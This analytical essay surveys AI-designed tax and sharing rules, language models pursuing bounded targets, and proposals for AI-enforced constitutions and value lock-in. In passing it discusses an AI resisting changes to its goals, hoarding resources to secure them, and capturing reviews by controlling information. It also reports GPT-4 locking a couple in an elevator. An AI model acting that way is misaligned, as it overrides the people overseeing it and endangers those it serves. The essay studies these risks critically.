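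Deng gave the opposite account in his speech, where modernization was the goal and Party leadership was a condition for reaching it. While the economy grows and the Party stays in power, the two accounts imply nearly the same behavior, so telling them apart requires cases in which the aims conflict. In 1989 the army killed protesters in Beijing, and the leaders accepted foreign sanctions and slower growth. That suggests they put power first, but Deng could have replied that disorder would have hurt the economy more. The centralization after 2013 is also ambiguous, because leaders who accept lower output to tighten control might not know how much output they are losing. The decisive case would be one in which the leaders believed that another party could modernize China faster and had to choose whether to step aside, but they have avoided that choice by banning competitors.

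Leaders may also differ in what they hold fixed. Abolishing the term limit helped Xi stay in office, but it had no obvious benefit for growth and removed a rule that might have protected the Party from a bad leader.

China's leaders could choose to end the Party's monopoly on power, as other ruling parties have done. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang tolerated a new opposition party in 1986, lifted martial law the next year and held the presidency until 2000. The Soviet Communist Party gave up its constitutional guarantee of power in 1990 and had lost power by the end of 1991. Public protest helped persuade the leaders in both places, but Chinese police now buy software that makes protest less likely.

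## Experiments in which AI designs taxes and sharing rules

Since 2020, several research teams have let AI programs search for taxes and sharing rules by testing them on simulated people. A computer can test a tax this way much faster than China's government can test a policy on real counties, which can take years. It can also start every test from the same economy, whereas the choice of counties biases China's results. The experiments are small, but they make it easy to see which parts of a policy the program chose and which its designers chose.

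### A program that learns to tax

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated an economy of four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. A program called the planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the workers. It can observe their trades but not their skills.

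Each worker tries to maximize

*u* = (*C*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*

where *C* is the worker's coins, *L* is the labor it has done, and *η* measures how quickly extra coins lose their value. If *η* is 0.5, for example, going from 100 coins to 121 is worth as much as going from 400 to 441. Rich workers therefore have less reason to keep working, and a high tax weakens that reason further.

The planner's objective in the main experiment was equality multiplied by productivity. An invented example shows how this works, with equality measured from 0 to 1. The last column squares equality to give it more weight.

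| Taxes | Output | Equality | Equality × output | Equality² × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.40 | 400 | 160 |
| Moderate | 800 | 0.60 | 480 | 288 |
| High | 600 | 0.75 | 450 | 338 |

A planner that maximizes equality times output chooses moderate taxes, while one that maximizes equality squared times output chooses high taxes. Each would be right by its own standard, and simulation cannot show which standard is better.

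The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher score. The learning happens in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the workers learn how to earn and trade under the current taxes.
2. In the outer loop, the planner learns which taxes produce a higher score once the workers have responded.

The two loops can destabilize each other, because new taxes change how the workers should behave, and their new behavior changes which taxes are best. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by starting the loops at different times. They phased in the penalty for labor, then exposed the workers to random taxes, and only afterward let the planner learn.

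They compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a simplified version of US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy where each person makes one decision, the planner's taxes were almost the same as the formula's. In the larger economy, the planner's score for equality multiplied by productivity was about 12 percent higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6 percent higher with ten.

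The comparison was fairly demanding because Zheng and colleagues had tuned the formula to perform as well as it could. The formula did worse because it treats each worker's response to taxes as independent of the others'. In the simulation, the best builder bought less wood and stone when its taxes rose, so prices fell and the poorest workers, who sold these materials, earned less.

Unlike any of the alternative systems, the planner in the four-worker economy set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on incomes just below and just above that range. It outperformed the other systems even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less. It also chose different rates when the researchers changed the map or moved the most skilled workers away from the best resources. Zheng and colleagues say that the economies are too complex for these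 schedules to be explained intuitively. A citizen who asked why middle incomes were taxed at the highest rates could be told only that this schedule had scored highest.

The taxes adapted, but the workers could not change the objective. They could work less or avoid tax, and the planner accounted for both when setting taxes. In other runs, the researchers replaced the objective with an average of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to those with low incomes. The planner again came first, but Saez's formula, which had often lost to the US tax on the first objective, always beat it on the second.

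*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of objective. It adds that the results hold only if people cannot respond in ways the simulation leaves out. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income or vote out the government. Zheng and colleagues said that their AI-designed taxes were not ready for use, and a follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse its results for actual policymaking either.

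### A sharing rule that won votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people supplied the AI's objective. The researchers, mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a program to find a rule for sharing money that players of an online game would vote for.

In each round of the four-player game, one person, the head player, receives 10 coins, and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the group. Everyone decides privately how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule determines how to share it.

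Suppose the other three players have 2 coins each and contribute both, while the head player contributes 5 of its 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Koster and colleagues began with three standard rules, which would divide the fund as follows.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
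| Liberal egalitarian | Share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the first, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so contributions shrink over time. The second encourages players to contribute but leaves the inequality in place. The third favors the poorer players, but the head player gets back half of what it put in and has little reason to contribute more.

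Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A reinforcement-learning program then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The team tested this rule on new people, added their data to the training data and repeated the process.

In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the program's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for one of them. Each vote added 25 percentage points to that rule's chance of being used in the last rounds, which were paid, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

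| Rival rule | Vote for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66 percent |
| Libertarian | 61 percent |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55 percent |
| Rule trained on perfectly self-interested players | 57 percent |
| Human referees | 63 percent |

The team trained former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The program's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal groups, where it won 47 percent of the vote, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

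The fourth comparison matters most for judging simulations. Koster and colleagues replaced the imitations of people with simulated players who learned only to maximize their own coins, much as the workers in the AI Economist did. The resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the head player. It should have won three votes out of four, but real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. When all four players started with equal amounts, the two rules did about equally well. A simulation of purely self-interested people can therefore be a good guide in one setting and a poor one in another, and its designers may not know which setting they are in.

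The players' preferences shaped the sharing rule, but the researchers fixed the method for counting preferences. Each player had one vote between two rules and could not propose a third or demand that a minority be able to block a change. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections for minorities, like those in law, to the program's objective. In their game, the poorer players needed the head player's coins, so neglecting that player hurt them too. A minority whose contribution nobody needed would not be protected in this way.

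They also reject "AI government", in which programs make policy without human intervention. They describe their method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to adopt or reject.

### Language models as taxpayers and voters

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays up to 100 workers who, unlike the simulated workers of 2021, can hold opinions about taxes. Each has a written description and an earning ability drawn from US census data. One is a 32-year-old who runs a technology startup and feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose their weekly hours. After each simulated tax year, another copy of the model reads a record of what has worked so far and adjusts the tax brackets.

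The paper's summary claims that this planner improved welfare relative to Saez's formula, but its detailed results do not support that. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare 93 percent above current US rates, while a tuned version of Saez's approach raised it 114 percent. (The search for the tuned version started from the planner's own answer, which gave it some help.)

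Neither figure estimates what real Americans would gain. The welfare measure divides each worker's utility by their income, so a worker who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as one who earns $200,000. In the main version, a worker also loses utility when the model predicts that someone with that worker's description would dislike the tax.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner each year from candidates who published platforms. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others. The workers could replace the planner, which workers in the AI Economist could not do, but the researchers still chose majority rule and the measure of welfare.

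It is doubtful that these results carry over to people. The main experiments had no human participants, and a small language model's simulation of how a teacher or an entrepreneur reacts to a tax may be little more than a stereotype. Karten and colleagues matched the workers' incomes to census data, but they sampled age, occupation and other traits separately, so the combinations are only roughly realistic. Their elections reproduce familiar problems of majority rule, but the model was trained on human writing that describes those problems. A better test, modelled on the work of Koster and colleagues, would be to train one sharing rule on language-model players and another on data from people, then let new people vote between them.

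### Targets instead of quantities to maximize

All these planners maximize a quantity such as welfare or votes, so no amount is ever enough. Ashby's homeostat, by contrast, stopped changing once its needles were within their limits. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have several bounded targets like these, where too much is as bad as too little.

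A simple way to write such a goal is

score = −*w*₁(*x*₁ − *s*₁)² − *w*₂(*x*₂ − *s*₂)² − …

Here each *x* is a quantity, *s* is its set point and *w* is its importance. Suppose an AI in the drought country has to provide 100 liters of water per person a day and keep 100 days of water in the reservoir, and both targets are equally important. If it provides 100 liters but can keep only 80 days, it scores −400. If it splits the shortfall evenly, with 90 liters and 90 days, it scores −200. It gains nothing from supplying more than 100 liters. An AI that maximized liters plus days would prefer 150 liters and 60 days to meeting both targets, because the total would be 210 instead of 200.

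*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue bounded targets when the targets are explained to them. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in runs of 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much of a resource to consume, and a small random change raised or lowered the quantity.

Both models mostly kept close to the target when they had only one. When they had two, they often managed both for a while and then let one quantity rise far above its target, although the two quantities didn't affect each other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 227 above its target of 100. In another, it consumed more and more of one resource, reaching 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 above the target. It could have avoided this simply by consuming nothing and waiting, which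 both models did successfully when they had one target.

Another task rewarded balance between two quantities with no upper limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku split its effort between them for ten steps and then put everything into one for the rest of the run. An explicit hint about balancing the two improved performance, but some runs still failed this way.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures systematic but report no failure rates. They chose examples to illustrate the kinds of failure and released the raw logs, so others could count how often each kind occurred. Without that count, it is hard to say whether runaways were typical. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, which may do better. Because the models only received their targets as instructions, the tests don't show how an AI would behave if its designers had trained it to pursue bounded goals from the start.

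The cause is also uncertain. The models may have copied their own recent actions from the record of the conversation, or they may have learned in training that more is usually better. In either case, by the end of the run they were no longer following the target in their instructions. A government that wrote a water guarantee into an AI's instructions would need to check the AI's behavior over a long period, because a short trial might end before the failure began.

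### Whether bounded goals make an agent easier to correct

Pihlakas claims that an agent with bounded goals would resist correction less than a maximizer, because once it has met its targets, it has little left to do and little reason to stop people from giving it new ones. He also wants such an agent to assume that its targets may change, and to treat being agreeable as one of its goals.

The first part of this argument works only for an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose parliament plans to lower the water guarantee from 100 liters to 60. If the AI judges the future by its present target, delivering 60 liters scores −1,600, so it has a reason to prevent the change even though every target is met today. If it judges each day by whatever target applies that day, it has no reason to resist, but it may have a reason to persuade parliament to set an easy target. Pihlakas says an agent should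 neither resist changes to its targets nor bring them about, and he admits the details still need work and testing.

His other two suggestions might help, but they have little to do with bounded goals, since designers could also try to make a maximizer agreeable or tell it to expect new instructions. The tests in *BioBlue* don't settle the matter because they measured how well the models held their targets, not how they reacted to correction. Researchers could learn more about this by changing a target halfway through a run, or by giving a model a chance to prevent the change.

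A bounded goal may also fail to limit what an agent does to achieve it. Suppose the AI loses 10,000 points if the reservoir runs dry, and the chance of that is 1 percent. Its expected loss is 100 points. A second reservoir cuts the chance to 0.1 percent and the expected loss by 90 points. A third cuts the chance to 0.01 percent and the expected loss by another 9 points, and a fourth cuts the loss by 0.9. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if building loses the AI no points, it will keep building reservoirs and acquiring land, money and power to make certain it stays within its limits.

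Pihlakas anticipates a version of this objection. He imagines an AI that spends the whole universe's resources on verifying that it is safe, and replies that safety measures need limits too. If the AI in the example loses 5 points for each reservoir because reservoirs disturb the surrounding land, it builds the second and third but not the fourth. The reply works if the designers have attached a penalty to every way of gathering resources. They could easily miss one, as Battle did when his robot met all its limits by spinning on the spot.

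An agent that reacts only after a quantity leaves its limits would not hoard resources against future shocks, but it also would not start building a new reservoir until the existing one had run low.

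## A constitution enforced by AI

In the tax and sharing experiments, the researchers could stop the program or change its objective at any time. Finnveden et al. and MacAskill ask what would happen if an AI had to serve one objective indefinitely. They describe how a government could have AI enforce a constitution for millions of years, though they do not recommend it.

AI companies already publish documents called constitutions. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, these describe the values and behavior a developer intends for its own model. The constitution discussed here would instead govern a whole society.

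### From a text to an enforcer

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill first supposes that one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily. It could then take four steps:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and consult the AGI when a clause is unclear.
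3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working AIs still serve the constitution after everything they have learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty.

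Written laws outlive their authors, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with a constitution's founders and then answer questions long after their deaths, so the government would preserve an interpreter of the constitution as well as its text.

### Keeping the goal while other things change

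Computers sometimes corrupt the data they store. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between one check and the next. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and uses the majority value, an error requires at least two copies to flip between checks, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 100 million. Running each part of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most common answer can protect the calculation in the same way.

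This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data center destroys every copy inside it, so the government would also need copies in distant places.

Error correction can't prevent changes that come from learning. An AI that supplies the drought country's water may learn that the wells are polluted and switch to desalination. This changes its beliefs and methods but not its goal of 100 liters per person. If the AI stores that goal separately from everything else it knows, it can keep learning without changing the goal. But humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if AGI does the same, new experience might occasionally shift its goals.

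They suggest several precautions. The government could frequently reset its AIs to a state it has already tested. Some AIs, such as researchers, need long experience for their work. Less experienced copies of such an AI could supervise it and approve each new design. Many AIs with slightly different backgrounds could vote on difficult decisions.

Voting removes random drift very effectively. If each of 11 AIs has a 10 percent chance of drifting independently, the chance that most of them drift is about 3 in 10,000. But if their training gave all 11 the same blind spot, they will all vote for the same mistake.

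### What the proposal assumes

Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an easier version would be enough here, because the AI would need only human-level ability and values close to its founders' own. A government without rivals could also use slow, expensive methods to check the AI. They think the easier version is probably solvable with enough time and investment. They think misaligned AI will probably take over if developers fail to solve it, so ordinary politics would not continue in that case either.

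Limits on what an AI system will do could also be lost when a new system replaces it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee such limits for its own AI, notes that AI systems already help to develop their successors. A guarantee therefore has to survive every handover from one system to the next. If it has a 99 percent chance of surviving each handover, it has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100. Comparing each new system with the stored original would stop small errors from accumulating, but the original might not understand a much more capable successor. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the government could improve its AI in small steps, with several older systems checking each new one, or stop improving it.

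*Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that being able to change an AI's goals is a safeguard against accidents, and that a permanent guarantee would deliberately remove it.

The other large assumption is that the government is dominant. Finnveden and colleagues think such a government would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. They argue that it could afford to assign an AI to watch each person, though they doubt this would be necessary. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall.

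They are confident in the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant government, and less sure that AI would keep pursuing its original goals. They are most confident that a society on Earth could last millions of years, because it could give up progress altogether. Leaving aside a possible encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

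MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. These figures are judgments that no experiment or historical record could confirm directly.

### One citizen, one vote

The weakest step in the proposal is applying old goals to situations their authors never imagined. Suppose the drought country's constitution gives every adult citizen one vote. When AI takes over enforcement, the country has ten million voters. Sixty years later, engineers learn to copy a human mind into a computer.

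The first person they copy is a dying judge, and the AI rules that she is still a citizen. It then gives a vote to the copy of a living engineer, because the copy remembers the same childhood and the constitution doesn't require a citizen to have a body. A third ruling lets companies employ such copies. Within a few years, one company employs eleven million copies of a loyal manager, and their votes decide every election.

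The text of the constitution has not changed, and elections take place on time. Each ruling reasonably extended the previous one. But the founders wanted the people to govern themselves, and now a company governs them. The founders never decided whether citizens must have bodies. The AI could have ruled at the start that they must, but then the judge would have lost her vote, as would anyone who later moved to a computer.

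Finnveden and colleagues accept that the difference between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the goal. They offer three signs of drift, which would work as follows in this case:

- The AI's decision plainly contradicts the original values. It doesn't here, because every citizen still has exactly one vote.
- A less-informed version of the AI hears a fair summary and is confident that the newer version has broken a rule it never wanted broken. The reloaded original would probably object on hearing that one company controls most of the votes.
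- The AI's judgment depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. The government could wake many copies of the original and tell half of them about the dying judge first and the other half about the company first. If the two groups disagree, the constitution has not settled the question.

The second test could catch the company, but it could also block moral progress. Many legislators in 1789 would have objected to a fair summary of a country where women vote. Finnveden and colleagues concede that good decisions often sound terrible in summary, so the less-informed version should object only when it is very sure. But the more certainty the government requires, the more real drift the test will miss.

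If the copies cannot agree, the government could choose a tolerable option, such as banning the copying of minds, and keep its AIs away from the arguments that caused the disagreement. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress. This is a good reply to the claim that such a constitution could not last, but it doesn't ensure that the AI understands the constitution correctly, because a government can keep a mistaken reading stable by forbidding anyone to examine it.

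Present-day models can already behave differently under the same fixed rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm.

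One conversation with an old model is only an illustration, but He and colleagues also tested remedies on 5,000 scenarios. Rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of models agree more often, and so did telling the models how to interpret the rules. Agreement is useful, though the models could still agree on a bad reading. He and colleagues point out that courts also have precedents, appeals and records of what legislators intended, while the usual methods of training AI on written principles have nothing comparable.

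*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the researchers who developed such a method as admitting that an AI's reading of "good for humanity" is "likely to vary by language and era". The paper recommends adding human decisions on particular cases to the principles. Those decisions would help with similar cases, but the drought country's founders could not have decided a case about copied minds.

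The alternative is to give the AI more discretion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution favoring judgment over rules should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. That seems right, but an AI with more discretion also has more power over what the constitution means.

### Endorsed sources of change

An AI-run institution could still allow the endorsed sources of change that Finnveden and colleagues describe, such as voting. The AI would stop a coup against the constitution but carry out an amendment that citizens had voted for. People who are unsure what future they want might agree to protect the conditions for deciding. Some stability may be necessary to keep a future dictator from locking in something worse.

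Building such an institution would take some of the same technology as fixing one set of values permanently. The AI would still need a goal that resists drift, but that goal would be to protect a procedure. It would have to recognize when citizens had used it properly. For example, if the eleven million copies voted for an amendment, the AI would have to decide whether that counted as a democratic vote.

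*Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes a way for the public to develop an AI model's principles over time, describes how a constitution loses its function if it is too fluid and eventually misrepresents its society if it is too rigid. The paper also raises the question of who should have custody of the constitution. The custodian could block a legitimate change while claiming to prevent drift.

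*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) discusses a similar problem for AI agents that manage buildings. It proposes that separate software enforce a set of rules on the agents, and that these rules be harder to amend than ordinary ones. The software checks the agents' actions against a digital model of the building, and that model can be wrong. The paper therefore treats the software as another institution to govern, and raises the questions of who would audit it and what an agent could do if it were wrongly blocked. The same questions would need answers if an AI enforced a national constitution, and its mistakes would have much greater consequences.

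Another approach is to make the arrangement expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new forms of global governance explicitly temporary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) describes a small-scale version, an AI with limited computing power and reach that serves one community and has an end date. People would then have to decide whether to continue it, as in Margaret Mead's proposal for her scholarly society.

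But some agreements work only if they bind early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI, and each promises the other a share of the benefits if it wins. Both may gain from the promise while neither knows who will win. If the agreement expires soon after the race ends, however, the winner can decline to renew it.

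### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could make itself permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues describe the same possibility and explain that it makes lock-in easier to start, because the leaders can spread the cost over time, develop the technology as they go, and decide later which values to fix.

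Whether this succeeds depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage has a 10 percent chance of failing. The government would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but it would eventually fall. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. MacAskill's example shows how the process could work, but not that real leaders could reduce their risk this quickly.

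*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025) also describes a hopeful version, in which an international convention could adopt a temporary constitution for one year, then renegotiate it with better information, taking as long as it needed to settle on a permanent one. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that this too could be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The difference between the hopeful version and such a slide is whether the people deciding on each extension could still realistically refuse it. Delegates who are free to go home can refuse, but refusal may be impossible if a leader controls the police.

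### How long would the goals last?

An invented calculation shows how much a review could matter. Suppose a serious shock hits a country once a decade, with a 20 percent chance each time of changing its core goals. Let *a* be the share of that risk that policy changes absorb, *r* the chance that a scheduled review revises the goals, and *T* the number of years between reviews. The average yearly chance of change is roughly

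0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − *a*) + *r*/*T*

and the average life of the goals is 1 divided by that number. With no absorption and no review, it is 1/0.02, or 50 years. If policy changes absorb 95 percent of the risk, it is 1/0.001, or 1,000 years. If the country also holds a review every 25 years with a 10 percent chance of revision, the yearly chance becomes 0.001 + 0.1/25 = 0.005, and the average life is 200 years.

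| Country | Average life of its core goals | Chance that they last a century |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption, no review | 50 years | 11 percent |
| Absorption only | 1,000 years | 90 percent |
| Absorption and a working review | 200 years | 59 percent |
| Absorption and a captured review | About 830 years | 89 percent |

With a working review, four in five changes to the core goals come through it (0.004 of the yearly rate of 0.005). A country without absorption changes its goals four times as often, but always because of a shock.

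The last row covers a case the basic model leaves out, in which officials who like the current goals choose the reviewers and decide what they may discuss, and the chance of revision drops from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The reviews still take place on schedule, but the goals last almost as long as they would without reviews. The AI could also capture a review, for instance by controlling the information reviewers see.

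The model also treats every change as equal, although a review could replace good goals with terrible ones. It assumes that shocks and reviews are independent, but people may be more willing to revise a goal just after it has failed them. If so, absorbing shocks might also make a country's reviews less effective. Reviewers, like central banks, may also fear that changing a goal will make people doubt the next one. Finally, absorbing shocks may only postpone trouble. A country that drains its wells to get through each drought could face a much worse water shortage later.

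### Does adaptation lock goals in?

The argument that it does starts from the difference between the first two rows. Better policy prevents the crises that once unsettled a government's goals, so those goals last 20 times as long, although nobody has decided that they deserve to. Written constitutions fit this pattern to some extent, since flexible ones tend to last longer. An AI that foresees droughts and epidemics could make a government's goals last much longer still, without suppressing protests.

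One reply is that broad goals leave a great deal undecided. A constitution that guarantees only elections, courts and water leaves open questions of religion, family life and land ownership. Its citizens might live in more varied ways over a thousand years than people do in a century under a detailed legal code. This is a good reason to fix as little as possible, though even a short constitution can leave out something important.

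Another reply is that changing the means can change the ends. Suppose the drought country creates a market in water permits. After a generation, people may think of water as property and no longer believe that everyone has a right to it. They might then vote to abolish the household guarantee. Technology has changed values before, and Finnveden and colleagues give agriculture as an example. But if the AI obeys only the original text, the government's core goal will stay the same even after the citizens' values change. This reply therefore works only where citizens can amend the constitution.

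A working review gives them a chance of revision, and the calculation suggests that even a modest chance matters. But the review is hard to keep effective. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that people would gradually lose the ability to use it. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention amplify visible crises. Governments respond by delegating more decisions to AI, which is faster than people, and officials lose the skills they would need to challenge it. Values that designers fixed in 2026 could then still guide governments in 2050, after people had come to care about something else, such as the welfare of digital minds.

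MacAskill expects advanced AI to prevent most disruptions under such a government, whereas Sahoo expects constant emergencies that crowd out long-term planning. The old values remain in place in both accounts, so neither calm nor constant emergencies would be evidence against lock-in.

Sahoo models people's capacity to challenge AI decisions with the equation

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − 0.08*D*ₜ − 0.09*U*ₜ)

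Here *C* is capacity, *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. If people delegate every decision and don't use their capacity, they lose 17 percent of what remains each year. His simulations reach a point of no return after about 18 years, and formal channels for challenging decisions delay it only to about 25 years.

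Sahoo reports that this outcome appears under every set of values he tried. But the equation has no term that lets capacity grow, so training more experts or practicing more often could never raise it. Decline is therefore largely an assumption of the model. He acknowledges that the model is deterministic and his estimates are uncertain.

His historical evidence is also weak. He says US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 percent of federal spending to about 52 percent. The dollar amounts and the percentages cannot both be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

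His idea of "legitimacy laundering" is more persuasive and does not depend on the model. A government can open a formal channel for objections, have AI systems review them, and reject nearly all. People who see that the channel exists may then accept even more delegation. A captured constitutional review could have the same effect.

His rough estimate for disuse also suggests a problem with holding reviews 25 years apart. If unused capacity shrinks by 9 percent a year, less than a tenth remains by the next review. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for long-term planning and a rule that people must deliberate on some important decisions themselves, even when AI could decide faster. He accepts that this would be inefficient but considers it necessary to keep people able to govern.
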